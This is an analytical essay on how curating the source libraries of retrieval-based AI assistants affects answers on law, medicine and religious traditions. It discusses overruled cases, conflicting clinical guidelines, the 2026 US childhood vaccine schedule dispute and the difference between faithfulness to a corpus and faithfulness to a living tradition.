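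An unlabelled library is dangerous and easy to build by accident. Law reports print the majority opinion and the dissents one after another under the same case name. Once software splits them into passages, a paragraph from the middle of Stevens's dissent looks like any other part of *Bowers*. A reader who checked the citation would find a real case containing those exact words. Magesh and colleagues found that assistants do confuse speakers in this way. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, credited a court with recognising players' property rights in a virtual world, when the court was only describing what the defendant company had announced.

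Labelling dissents is relatively easy because each one opens with its author's name and the word "dissenting". The builder has to copy that heading onto every passage cut from the dissent and make sure it reaches the model.

### Overruled cases survive in other cases

An AI assistant can repeat the rule from an overruled case even if the case is deleted from its library, because later opinions describe it. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court judged abortion restrictions by whether they placed an "undue burden" on women. The Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. Two years later, Lexis+ AI still gave the undue-burden test as current law, citing a different case that described *Casey* and had not been overturned. Removing *Casey* from the library would not have prevented the error, because the library would still have contained that case and thirty years of opinions that applied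 the test.

Another of the three products, Ask Practical Law AI, made the same mistake even though the articles it drew on discussed the reversal, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

When an AI assistant relies on an overruled case, leaving out the citation can be worse than including it. Westlaw's assistant stated an exception to a rule about courts of equity without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues traced the wording to a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case marked with a red warning flag. If so, the overruled case shaped the answer, but readers never saw the flag that would have warned them.

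Across the three products, 23% to 38% of the false or misleading answers involved inapplicable authority, meaning a source from the wrong court or jurisdiction, about the wrong statute, or no longer good law. These systems have changed since 2024, so the rates are out of date, but these types of error are not limited to one product.

The right answer can also change soon after a test. Ask Practical Law AI said that the Fifth Circuit allowed a ban on gun purchases by people under domestic-violence restraining orders. Its own source reported that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal law barring such people from possessing guns, so the researchers marked the answer false. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in June 2024, about two months after the researchers finished testing that product.

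Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a service that records how later decisions treated it. The main ones are Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Their editors make mistakes. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, started from an earlier expert review of these services and kept 329 pairs of cases on which the reviewer's judgment was clear. A citator had wrongly flagged ten of the pairs they used as negative. In over 19% of the pairs, more than one label was acceptable, since reasonable lawyers can disagree about whether a court "criticized" or "questioned" a precedent.

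Demir and Canbaz could retrieve only 239 of the 329 citing opinions from CourtListener, a free public collection. Some of the missing 27% may be there under citations that the collection cannot resolve. But an assistant built on a free library could easily have a precedent without the later decision that undermined it, and nothing in its texts would show that the later decision was missing.

They then gave models the relevant paragraphs and asked how the later court had treated the earlier case. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose correctly among five broad categories 79.1% of the time, but always choosing the most common category would have scored 65%. Gemini identified 21 of the 30 precedents that a court had invalidated.

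Whole opinions are harder. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of Supreme Court decisions and asked which earlier cases each had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named them all correctly in 73% of 236 tests and GPT-5 in 71%. GPT-5 scored 82% on decisions since 1954 but only 35% on those before 1882, though there were just 17 of these. Current models would probably do better on both tests. For now, a curator with access to a citator has good reason to load its labels rather than leave the model to work them out.

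### Commentary and headnotes

Textbooks, practice guides and articles are persuasive authority at most, but they explain the law more clearly than judges do. A library containing only these sources has large gaps. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, more than 90,000 resources by the company's count. In a study by Magesh and colleagues, it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, against 25% for Westlaw's assistant and 18% for Lexis+ AI, both of which could search cases and statutes. The study attributes the difference to the narrower library.

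Headnotes are short summaries of a case's points of law, which publishers print above the opinion. They are not part of the decision. In 1906 the Supreme Court rejected an argument that rested on a headnote, partly because the headnote had misstated the case. Westlaw's assistant searched headnotes along with the cases, and a retriever may well rank headnotes higher, since dense retrievers tend to rank explanatory text highly. If the assistant draws on a headnote but cites the case, the reader cannot tell whether the wording came from a judge or an editor.

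Software now writes some of these summaries. According to DiNatale's *Faster Insight Across Your Legal Research with AI Summaries in Lexis+®* (2026), Lexis generates one when a user opens a decision of more than 5,000 characters that has no editorial summary or headnotes. This makes neglected decisions easier to use, but it is worth marking on each passage whether an editor or a model summarised the case.

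### Six databases and one set of cases

Legal databases differ in more than their choice of texts. In *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, Mart (2017) ran the same fifty searches in Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. Each search covered only the reported cases of one federal jurisdiction, so the six collections were almost identical. Law students then judged the relevance of the top ten results for each search in each database, 3,000 in all.

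On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's top ten, 25% appeared in two, and about 7% appeared in all six. Reviewers judged 67% of Westlaw's results and 57% of Lexis's relevant, compared with 40% to 45% for the other four databases. The relevance scores are less reliable than the overlap figures because reviewers who checked the same searches agreed only moderately.

Mart ran the search "right to receive information" in four of the databases in 2013 and again in 2016. Google Scholar returned the same ten cases in a different order. Fastcase returned ten new ones. Two were too recent to have appeared in 2013, but the other eight were already in the database and appeared in 2016 because the ranking had changed.

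These figures are out of date. A clarification in ABA Journal's *Legal Technology* dates the data to 2015, and since then LexisNexis has bought Ravel and Thomson Reuters has bought Casetext. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2023) revisited the study without rerunning it, and nobody appears to have published a full replication. A replication would be more useful now than in 2015 because an assistant's model, unlike a lawyer, usually cannot look past the first ten results.

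### What current assistants search, and how they perform

Thomson Reuters says that CoCounsel Legal relies on Westlaw for primary law, meaning cases, statutes and regulations. Its Practical Law service also includes Deep Research, which plans and carries out a longer search (Thomson Reuters, 2026). LexisNexis said that Lexis+ AI had access to its whole repository, including case law, agency decisions and treatises. These descriptions name databases, but a lawyer would still need to know which trial courts each one covers, how far back it goes, and whether the assistant can filter out unpublished opinions.

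The best recent comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), leaves out the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. It put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had produced them. The specialists and ChatGPT were equally accurate, at 80%. The specialists scored six points higher for citing relevant and valid authority, which supports the case for a curated library of sources. ChatGPT did better on authority only on questions that depended on the newest information. It could search the web, while specialist products often search only their own databases.

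The 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction caused more trouble. Scores on them fell by an average of 14 points, though ChatGPT's did not fall. The test may understate the difficulty, because the questions specified which jurisdiction's law to search, and a real client may not know this.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when none of the holdings offered is correct. Each question quoted a court citing an earlier case and asked which of five holdings the court had attributed to that case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir swapped the correct holding for a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. Six inexpensive chat models, at low reasoning settings, still picked a holding 38% to 86% of the time. Jev, a model that gives probabilities instead of text, did so 30% of the time, but it also rejected all the holdings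 in 26% of the questions that did have a correct one.

A multiple-choice test is not legal research, and stronger models might be more cautious. But the same behavior could lead to a bad citation when a library has a gap, because the assistant could present the nearest case it has as support. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support.

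Removing the source texts altogether would be worse. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 21 models on supplying case citations from memory, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100 at recovering the exact citations.

### The case for leaving texts out

Courts regularly discard authority, and a curator who leaves out the same material is not censoring anyone. The California Supreme Court can order the "depublication" of a lower court's opinion, after which lawyers generally may not cite it in the state's courts. Someone facing eviction next week needs the rule that the judge will apply. A dissent, an overruled case and three unpublished opinions could make that rule hard to find or, as with the question about medical leave, make it look doubtful. Leaving them out also makes the library smaller and easier to check.

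This is a strong argument for excluding such texts from a tool that tells the public what the law is now, but a weaker one for excluding them from a research tool. Courts grade decisions to tell judges which ones to follow, but a lawyer may want to predict a judge's behaviour, challenge a precedent or establish what the law was in 1990. A man trying to clear an old conviction needs to know that *Bowers* was good law at the time. Keeping the texts but leaving them out of ordinary searches would serve both the public and researchers, if the labels are reliable and the software enforces the filter.

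### Old texts and the meaning of "bear arms"

Judges also use collections of text to find a law's "ordinary meaning", which is what its words meant to the public when legislators adopted them. In legal corpus linguistics, a researcher searches a large body of dated writing for a phrase and counts how often people used it in each sense. The people who assemble the collection can affect the count through their choice of texts.

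The Second Amendment, adopted in 1791, protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this right covers individuals with no connection to a militia. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, pointed to linguists' evidence that writers of the period mostly used "bear arms" in a military sense. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that a phrase's meaning is not limited to the context in which it most often appears. He also objected to the sources, saying that records of congressional debates would rarely mention bearing arms except in connection with the army or the militia.

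Ten years later, the linguist Dennis Baron, who had co-written the linguists' brief in *Heller*, searched two much larger collections from Brigham Young University. The Corpus of Founding Era American English, with about 138 million words, contained 281 examples of "bear arms", and the Corpus of Early Modern English, with nearly 1.3 billion, contained 1,572. After Baron removed duplicates, about 1,500 remained, and all but a handful referred to war, soldiering or organised armed action.

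The new collections partly answer Scalia's objection about sources because they reach well beyond Congress. But the founding-era collection still draws heavily on statesmen's papers, printed works and legal documents. A farmer who carried a gun to protect his sheep had little reason to write about it, and libraries had little reason to keep any letter in which he did. Ethan Herenstein, a critic of the method, argued in 2017 that a sense of a word may be common in a corpus because people often wrote about that subject, not because readers would have rejected the other senses.

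Thomas Lee, then a justice of Utah's supreme court, and Stephen Mouritsen defended corpus searches in 2018. They argued that judges who don't search a corpus rely on intuition or on a dictionary of their choice, and that nobody else can check an intuition by repeating it. That is a good reason to publish the search and the collection, but it doesn't settle what the count proves. James Phillips and Josh Blackman, who studied the founding-era corpus, also found that the military sense of "bear arms" dominated. They still thought Scalia's opinion was more convincing than Stevens's.

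*Heller* is still the law, and the Supreme Court extended it in 2022. An assistant that searched only court decisions would therefore say that "bear arms" means carrying weapons in case of confrontation. If it searched only the founding-era texts, it would probably describe military service.

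## Medicine: rival guidelines, superseded advice and licensed content

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for preventing or treating a condition. Doctors follow it because they trust the evidence and the people who assessed it, not because they have to, whereas American judges must follow a Supreme Court ruling whatever historians think of its reasoning. Rival bodies can also publish guidelines that disagree. Better evidence settles some of these disagreements, but a recommendation also depends on value judgments that no trial can supply.

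### From evidence to recommendation

A guideline panel starts with a narrow question, such as whether adults with a certain heart condition should take a certain drug. Reviewers collect the relevant trials, estimate the benefits and harms, and rate their confidence in the estimates. The panel then decides whether the benefits justify the harms, the cost and the trouble to patients, and how strongly to word its advice. NICE, for example, tells doctors to "offer" a treatment when the case for it is strong and to "consider" it when the benefits and harms are more closely balanced.

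Suppose trials show that if 1,000 people take a blood thinner for a year, it prevents six strokes and causes four serious bleeds. If a panel regards a stroke as w times as bad as a bleed, the drug does more good than harm when

6w > 4,

which means when w is above two-thirds. A panel that considers a stroke twice as bad as a bleed will recommend the drug, and one that considers a bleed twice as bad as a stroke (w = 0.5) will not. Cost can divide them too. At £500 per person per year, each prevented stroke costs about £83,000, which one health system might pay and another refuse. Both panels have read the trials correctly.

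Guidelines often put the reasoning behind a recommendation in a separate chapter or document, so an assistant may retrieve the recommendation without it. If the library holds only one panel's guideline, the user sees that panel's value judgment presented as medical fact.

Clinical guidelines often conflict. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) cites an analysis of advice on preventing heart disease that grouped recommendations into 124 clusters and found consistent advice in only 44. Xie and Du studied 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. More than nine in ten of the conflicts arose only in patients who met two sets of conditions at once. For example, one panel may recommend the drug to protect the kidneys while another advises against it in people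 with low blood pressure, so a patient with kidney disease and low blood pressure gets opposite advice.

When the researchers mixed pairs of rules with unrelated ones, standard models found only 8% to 18% of the conflicting pairs. Naphade's models detected about 90% of conflicts, but in passages that argued for or against a single claim. Here a model had to work out whether two sets of conditions could apply to the same patient.

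Xie and Du's own system, which translates each rule into formal logic and checks for overlaps, did far better. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because Xie and Du built the test from the system's output after experts had corrected it. The system also mistranslated about a fifth of the 565 rules they checked. More than half of those errors omitted some context, such as a condition that appeared only in a heading, so advice for people with type 2 diabetes could become advice for everyone.

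### Two childhood vaccine schedules

Until recently, the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics, the largest professional association of US paediatricians, recommended much the same childhood vaccines. On 5 January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, issued a much shorter list of vaccines recommended for all children, but the Academy kept its own schedule.

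Sources differ on the size of the cut. *The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, reports a fall from 17 diseases to 11, and from 13 vaccines to seven. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *HHS Announces Changes to Recommended Vaccine Schedule for Children* (2026) gives the starting figure as 18 diseases. The government has used both figures. HHS's *CDC Acts on Presidential Memorandum to Update Childhood Immunization Schedule* gives 18 for 2024, but a government fact sheet summarised in epocrates' *CDC intends to update childhood immunization schedule* (2026) gives 17 for late 2024.

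The likely explanation is RSV, a respiratory virus. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*, the CDC's "All Children" category included RSV protection for infants whose mothers were not vaccinated against the virus until January, when the CDC moved the same advice to the high-risk category. Some counts may leave this protection out because it is an injection of antibodies and not strictly a vaccine.

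| Diseases | Number | Position in the January 2026 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, Hib, pneumococcal disease, polio, measles, mumps, rubella, HPV, chickenpox | 11 | Vaccination for all children |
| Rotavirus, COVID-19, influenza, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, meningococcal disease | 6 | Vaccination for risk groups, or after a discussion between family and clinician |
| RSV | 1 | Protection for infants, now listed under high-risk groups |

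These totals include some changes that HHS made in late 2025. The January schedule also reduced the HPV vaccine from two or three doses to one. It did not ban any vaccine, and insurers generally still had to cover the six that lost their routine status.

The Academy's schedule has much stronger scientific support. For the earlier federal schedule, which it resembled, CDC experts reviewed the evidence and an outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, debated it in public. KFF points out that the January schedule went through neither step. HHS argued that the United States recommended more vaccines than comparable countries and that a shorter list would improve public confidence. The new schedule's closest model was Denmark's, which differed only in omitting chickenpox. But none of the 20 countries in the government's comparison targeted as few diseases as Denmark, and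 ten of them targeted at least 14.

A short vaccine schedule can still be reasonable in some countries. A country that reliably tests pregnant women for hepatitis B can vaccinate only the newborns at risk, but one that misses many infected mothers has a stronger reason to vaccinate every baby. Denmark's schedule is therefore a legitimate medical choice, but it may not suit the United States.

The Academy and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked the January schedule, suspended 13 people whom Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had appointed to the advisory panel, and set aside the panel's votes. This returned the schedule to its May 2025 version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. Murphy ruled on how Kennedy had made the decisions, not on their scientific merit, according to the Arizona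 Public Health Association's *Issues a Preliminary Injunction*.

The government appealed only the suspension of the panel's members. Its lawyers acknowledged in *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that the earlier schedule "continues regardless of this appeal". *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some appeal judges questioned the suspension at a hearing on 6 October. A government victory would let the panel meet and vote again, but would not by itself restore the January list.

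President Trump has kept pressing for the shorter list. An order of 10 August 2026 revived it and gave HHS 90 days to develop proposals, according to Groom Law Group's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*. That period ended on 8 November. KFF judged in *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) that the order was unlikely to have an immediate or sweeping effect. So the older schedule appears to remain the CDC's official one in December 2026.

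The August order is newer than the schedule in force and comes from a higher office, so a retriever that ranks texts by date and authority could put the wrong one first. An assistant that uses a library copied from the CDC between 5 January and 16 March could also keep giving advice that a court has blocked.

Suppose a parent asks, "Should my healthy two-month-old have the rotavirus vaccine?" The table gives answers that would be faithful to four different libraries.

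| What the corpus holds | A corpus-faithful answer | What the parent would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| The CDC's January 2026 schedule | Discuss it with your doctor | A court has blocked this schedule, and the Academy recommends the vaccine |
| The Academy's schedule | Yes, all healthy infants should have it | HHS tried to end the routine recommendation |
| Both, without dates or legal status | The authorities disagree, so ask your doctor | The CDC text is not in force |
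| Both, with dates and legal status | Yes. The Academy recommends it, and a court has blocked the CDC's attempt to drop its routine recommendation | Little that affects the decision |

Including both schedules without labels produces an answer that sounds balanced but gives a suspended document the same standing as a current one. Location also matters because, according to KFF, 24 states had stopped using federal recommendations as their source by January 2026, up from 13 the previous September. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians said they could no longer send families to the CDC for trusted information.

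These answers are inferences from the texts, not observations of real products. A real product might do better by drawing on a live search, or worse by relying on old training data. The tests of medical assistants covered so far do not show which happens. Lotan and colleagues checked whether OpenEvidence's citations existed, and Lewis and colleagues tested answers from a single British publisher. A direct test would put the rotavirus question to several products and record which schedule each follows, whether it mentions the other, and whether it mentions the court order.

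### ME/CFS and a registry of disputes

Myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) is a long-term illness in which symptoms typically get worse after exertion, sometimes after very little. In graded exercise therapy, patients increase their activity in fixed steps. NICE recommended it for ME/CFS in 2007 but told clinicians in 2021 not to offer it.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) published an assessment in 2023 that partly differs from NICE's. Chen (2026) reports in *ARCagent* that the two bodies disagree about PACE, a trial that compared graded exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and two other approaches. IQWiG found a short-term benefit from CBT, which NICE does not accept as a primary treatment for the illness.

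Chen built ARCagent, a question-answering system, to report such conflicts. Its library has 1,706 passages from ten sources. An American report from 2015 supplies 929 of them and IQWiG supplies 58. The model receives at most six passages per question. If the system drew six at random, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one came from IQWiG.

Chen improves those odds in two ways. The system limits each source to two of the six passages, and it uses a hand-written registry of four disputes, over graded exercise, CBT, diagnostic criteria and the name of the illness. If a question contains one of the registry's trigger phrases, the system adds one point to the score of each passage marked as part of the dispute. If the retrieved sources take different sides, it then instructs the model to report both positions and name who holds them.

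If no phrase matches, the system subtracts two points from the marked passages to avoid raising disputes nobody asked about. But a patient who asks how to "get my stamina back" may be asking about graded exercise without using a phrase on the list. Because NICE's passages on exercise are also marked, the patient could be less likely to see the warning than in a system with no registry.

Chen tested ARCagent on 1,200 questions in eight categories, including conflicts between guidelines, revisions to them and requests the system should decline. The questions were based on patient forums, clinicians' cases and the guidelines, and a language model reworded them. Chen listed the key points each answer should contain, and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, checked three times for each one. The score is the average share of key points covered. ARCagent writes its answers with Grok-4.20, so the most informative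 comparisons keep that model and change its input.

| What Grok-4.20 received | All questions | Conflict questions |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 91.1% | 87.6% |
| Passages from a simpler retriever | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| ARCagent without its guideline passages | 91.9% | 88.5% |
| ARCagent without IQWiG's passages | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| Full ARCagent | 95.3% | 92.5% |

The full system scored highest, and simpler retrieval did slightly worse than no library, which supports Chen's view that adding texts is not enough. But removing all the guideline passages, 99% of the library, lowered the overall score by only 3.4 points. Grok could apparently answer most of the test from its general training. Even without the German assessment, ARCagent scored over 90% on conflict questions, so scores may not depend much on whether the library contains both sides.

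Three medical graduate students who rated 50 question-and-answer pairs did not find the same advantage. They gave ARCagent an average of 93.6% and Grok alone 94.1%. That difference is too small to show that Grok was better, but it means the 95.3% is supported only by the judgment of a much weaker model than the ones it graded. Some test questions also came from guidelines in ARCagent's library, which favored it.

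The paper's main example has a similar weakness. Chen comments that Grok without the library treats graded exercise as an established approach when asked whether clinicians still recommend it. But the Grok answer that Chen prints says that major guidelines advise against it and cites NICE's concern about harm. ARCagent's answer adds the German dissent. It gives the major guidelines' position first, then reports that IQWiG found low-certainty evidence of short-term benefit for some patients, which is a sensible way to present a minority opinion.

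The registry can also introduce errors. In that answer the German finding concerns structured activity, but elsewhere Chen describes it as a finding about CBT. In another example, ARCagent is supposed to tell a clinician that the 2015 American criteria require cognitive impairment, but they accept either that or symptoms that worsen on standing. Hand-written descriptions of a dispute need the same checking as the guidelines they describe, because a mistake will reach everyone who asks about the dispute.

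Chen argues that such a library should include superseded guidelines so that no position disappears, but NICE's 2007 guideline is not among ARCagent's ten sources. A patient whose doctor prescribed graded exercise in 2015 might want to know why, and the old guideline would help explain it. Like an overruled case, the guideline would need a label and a filter that keeps it out of searches about current treatment.

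### Licences, advertising and a single publisher

Money affects which guidelines developers can load into an assistant. They can generally copy the US government's own publications for free, but the American Academy of Pediatrics sells the *Red Book*, its manual on childhood infections. A team without a budget might therefore include everything the CDC publishes on vaccines but little of the Academy's detailed guidance, without comparing the two on merit.

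OpenEvidence can pay for content or get it in exchange for access to its users. In July 2026 the company and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) announced that OpenEvidence's answers would draw on the Academy's policies and research, with links to the originals. The material includes the 2024–2027 *Red Book*, the journal *Pediatrics*, two other journals, a dermatology text and *Bright Futures*, a guide to children's routine check-ups. Mondira Ray, a paediatrician and senior vice president at OpenEvidence, said that in paediatrics "the AAP defines the standard of care".

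This agreement probably improves the answers to the vaccine question. But Ray's statement also acts as a rule for choosing sources, because if one body defines the standard, a curator has little reason to look for others. The Academy is a party to the lawsuit over the federal schedule, and a doctor who reads its advice should be able to see that HHS tried to adopt a different list. The *Red Book* edition in the agreement predates the split, so it cannot explain the dispute on its own.

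A licence can affect retrieval even when the source library includes articles on both sides. Suppose licences give a builder the full text of ten articles supporting one treatment, each cut into 20 passages, but only the abstracts of ten articles supporting its rival, each stored as one passage. The rival has half the articles but under 5% of the passages. If a retriever drew ten passages at random, there would be a 61% chance that none supported the rival. OpenEvidence does not publish its retrieval method, so this example shows only how a licence could bias an answer.

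OpenEvidence is free to verified US clinicians and earns money from advertising, including by drug companies. That is a reason to check whether its answers favour advertised drugs, but it is not evidence that they do. Outsiders could compare how often it recommends an advertised drug and an equally effective competitor that is not advertised. Content licences should be checked separately, since they can change what the retriever finds even if advertisers have no influence.

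Academic teams often avoid paid content by using public guidelines from one or two bodies, and they describe this choice as quality control. In *MED-COPILOT*, Chen, Patil and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on 118 guidelines from the World Health Organization and 525 from NICE. They write that they used only "internationally sanctioned authorities" to ensure reliability and safety. Lewis and colleagues similarly call NICE "a robust global standard".

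Both descriptions have some basis, since NICE publishes its methods and reviews evidence carefully. But NICE is a national body that makes recommendations for a health service with its own budget, and despite its reputation, the trade-offs it makes don't necessarily apply elsewhere. On ME/CFS, a library limited to NICE and the WHO would include NICE's position but not IQWiG's assessment of the same trial.

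MED-COPILOT, which combines guidelines with records of similar patients, raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 84.6% to 91.2%. Both sources seem to have helped. But each question has one correct option, so the evaluation could not show whether the system recognises when two competent panels disagree. Users can turn off the guidelines or the patient records, but this does not let them choose between guideline bodies.

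### Minority positions and refuted claims

A medical library can include rival sources without admitting every claim that contradicts the main guideline. A minority position usually comes from people who have considered the evidence but interpret uncertain results or weigh harms and costs differently. IQWiG's view of CBT and Denmark's short vaccine schedule are examples. A refuted claim is one that good evidence has shown to be false.

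The claim that vaccines cause autism has been refuted. Large studies, including one of more than 650,000 Danish children, found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Denmark, whose short vaccine schedule HHS used as a model, recommends the MMR vaccine for all children.

A refuted claim does not become a minority position when a high official makes it. When President Trump signed the August order, he said the three MMR vaccines could be "quite lethal" together but not when given separately (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Adds Flexibility to Childhood Vaccine Schedule in Attempt to Combat Autism*). Decades of use and safety monitoring contradict this. The CDC's altered page on autism is a similar case. A rule that admits anything from a federal agency would let that page in, so admission would have to depend on the evidence for a claim as well as on its publisher.

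Giving both sides equal space would mislead readers, who take the amount of space as a sign of how experts are divided. A retriever might find five passages that assert a link between vaccines and autism and five that reject it. A model that then writes one paragraph for each side could be faithful to its corpus, but a parent would reasonably conclude that the question is open. Equal space would also overstate the support for many genuine minority positions. For CBT in ME/CFS, a sentence on the German assessment and its uncertainty may be enough.

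The library should still include refuted claims, in documents that examine them. If a curator deletes every mention of autism from the vaccine texts, an assistant asked whether vaccines cause autism will either find nothing or fall back on its general training. A worried parent needs to hear that the claim is false and how researchers tested it.

The harder cases are claims that official bodies have not accepted but nobody has disproved. Patients with ME/CFS reported harm from graded exercise for years before NICE withdrew its recommendation. A curator who excluded those reports because they contradicted NICE's advice at the time would have removed some of the evidence that later helped change the guideline.

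## Can an answer be faithful to its corpus and unfaithful to the tradition?

In 2015, an assistant that drew only on NICE's guidelines could have recommended graded exercise for ME/CFS and quoted its source correctly. Patients were already reporting harm from the treatment, but checking the answer against the guidelines would have found no error. An answer can be faithful to its corpus without being faithful to the tradition, because checking it against the source texts does not compare it with the rest of the tradition.

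### Comparing an answer with texts and with a community

The argument has four steps.

1. To check whether an answer is corpus-faithful, a reader needs only the answer and the texts in the library.
2. To check whether it is tradition-faithful, a reader also needs to know how each position stands among the tradition's members. That depends on what the members do: they may adopt a position as their rule, tolerate it, teach it to their children or forget it.
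3. The members can change their minds while the library stays the same, and a curator can change the library while the members' views stay the same.
4. An answer can therefore match the texts and misrepresent the community.

The invented church shows both halves of the third step. If the synod votes next June to forbid cremation again and nobody updates the assistant, the handbook will still support the answer "the church permits cremation" in July, but the answer will be wrong. If instead the synod does nothing and the curator deletes the minority report, the assistant will no longer be able to describe the dissenters' case. Its faithfulness score would not fall, because everything it says about the majority would still have full support.

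Suppose a member asks, "Do all our congregations accept cremation?" The library holds only the synod's decrees and the handbook, which states that its rules apply in every congregation. Here are three possible answers.

| Answer | Do the texts support it? | Is it true to the church? |
|---|---|---|
| "The church permits cremation, and its rules apply in every congregation." | Yes | No, it implies that all congregations accept cremation |
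| "The church permits cremation, but some congregations decline to hold such funerals." | Only the first half | Yes |
| "The handbook permits cremation. My sources don't say whether every congregation accepts it." | Yes | Yes, but it is incomplete |

The second answer is true to the tradition but unsupported by the corpus. A model could produce it from its general training, as Magisterium AI probably did when it explained why popes had let abbots ordain monks. A builder who strictly limited answers to the library would delete the most useful sentence in the table. That may still be the right policy, since the member cannot check the sentence and the same model might invent a schism in another answer. The third answer has few drawbacks and misleads nobody, but a model will give it only if it detects that the handbook doesn't answer the question.

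None of this shows that answers faithful to the corpus are often unfaithful to the tradition. About 74% of the Islamic finance questions in SAHM concerned points on which the schools agree, and on such points a sound library will usually produce answers that are faithful to both. Answers are also more likely to be faithful to both if the library records votes, dissents and current customs, because the texts then describe each position's standing. But a high score for faithfulness to the corpus is not evidence that the library includes these records.

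### Why a tradition is more than its texts

The second step treats a tradition as something people do together. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took a similar view in *After Virtue* (1981), defining a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about which goods the tradition exists to pursue. His definition in a later book adds that members share some fundamental agreements and work out what these mean through conflict with outsiders who reject them and with each other over how to interpret them. *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberalism*, quotes both definitions and points out that members could not disagree without that shared background. So not every quarrel belongs to the tradition, but the synod's dissenters do, because they argue as members of the church and in its own assembly.

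On this view, a library of rulings records decisions but omits the discussion behind them. MacIntyre wrote that the life of a hospital, too, partly consists of "a continuous argument" about what good medicine is. The blog post *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition* quotes that passage and interprets it to mean that people conduct the argument mainly by practising in conflicting ways, and less by debating definitions. If that is right, no collection of documents can contain the whole argument.

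Texts can also outlive the people who used them. Kallenberg's *The Master Argument of MacIntyre's After Virtue* explains that a tradition is "socially embodied" when a community commits itself to an authoritative text and each generation works out afresh how to apply it. If the community dies out, so does the tradition, at least until another group forms around the same text. An assistant built on the dead community's library would still give corpus-faithful answers about what members of the community believe, even though none remain.

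Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain why some disputes never end even though the people in them argue reasonably. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points, judges or fixed season. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. All the teams model their play on the same admired team from the past, and each team's supporters call their own side the true champions. Nobody can look up who the champions are, because the supporters disagree about what a team must do well to deserve the title.

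Gallie calls a concept "essentially contested" when it meets seven conditions. People use it to praise an achievement, the achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably rank those parts differently. New circumstances keep changing what counts as doing well. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept and has some grasp of their criteria. All sides appeal to the same original example, and their rivalry plausibly keeps that example alive better than a victory for one of them would. Gallie thought "a Christian life" came closest to meeting all seven, ahead of art, democracy and social justice.

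Many disputes in law, religion and medicine are not of this kind. Court records show whether a court has blocked a vaccine schedule, and a good clinical trial can show whether a drug prevents strokes. Gallie drew the same contrast with science, where most theories are eventually decisively defeated. But his account fits better when a panel weighs the risk of strokes against the risk of bleeding, because the panel is ranking the parts of good care.

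MacIntyre believed that a healthy tradition can settle some of its own disputes by rational argument, so a library's curator could sometimes label a question "settled" because one side had lost the argument. Gallie, by contrast, saw no general principle for deciding between rival uses of an essentially contested concept. If Gallie is right, a curator who labels a question about the good Christian life "settled" is always giving one party's opinion.

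In his essay *Anthropology of Islam* (*Qui Parle*, 2009), the anthropologist Talal Asad calls Islam a "discursive tradition", in which Muslims teach one another the correct form and purpose of a practice and relate it to the Quran and hadith. He rejects the views that Islam has a fixed social structure and that it is whatever Muslims happen to believe or do. The teacher may be a scholar, a preacher, a Sufi master or "an untutored parent". Argument is a normal part of this teaching and does not mean that the tradition is in crisis. Scholars' teaching is much more likely than parents' to end up in a library.

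Asad also defines orthodoxy as "a relationship of power to truth", which exists wherever Muslims can require practices they consider correct and exclude others. By that definition, a Muslim curator who leaves out a text as unorthodox exercises a little of that power, even if the curator sees the job as clerical.

Asad's essay attributes widespread uniformity to modern communication techniques and control over them, rather than to tradition itself. Asad was not writing about AI, but an assistant that gives a million people the same ruling seems to be such a technique. If so, an assistant that wrongly reports a consensus could eventually help create that consensus.

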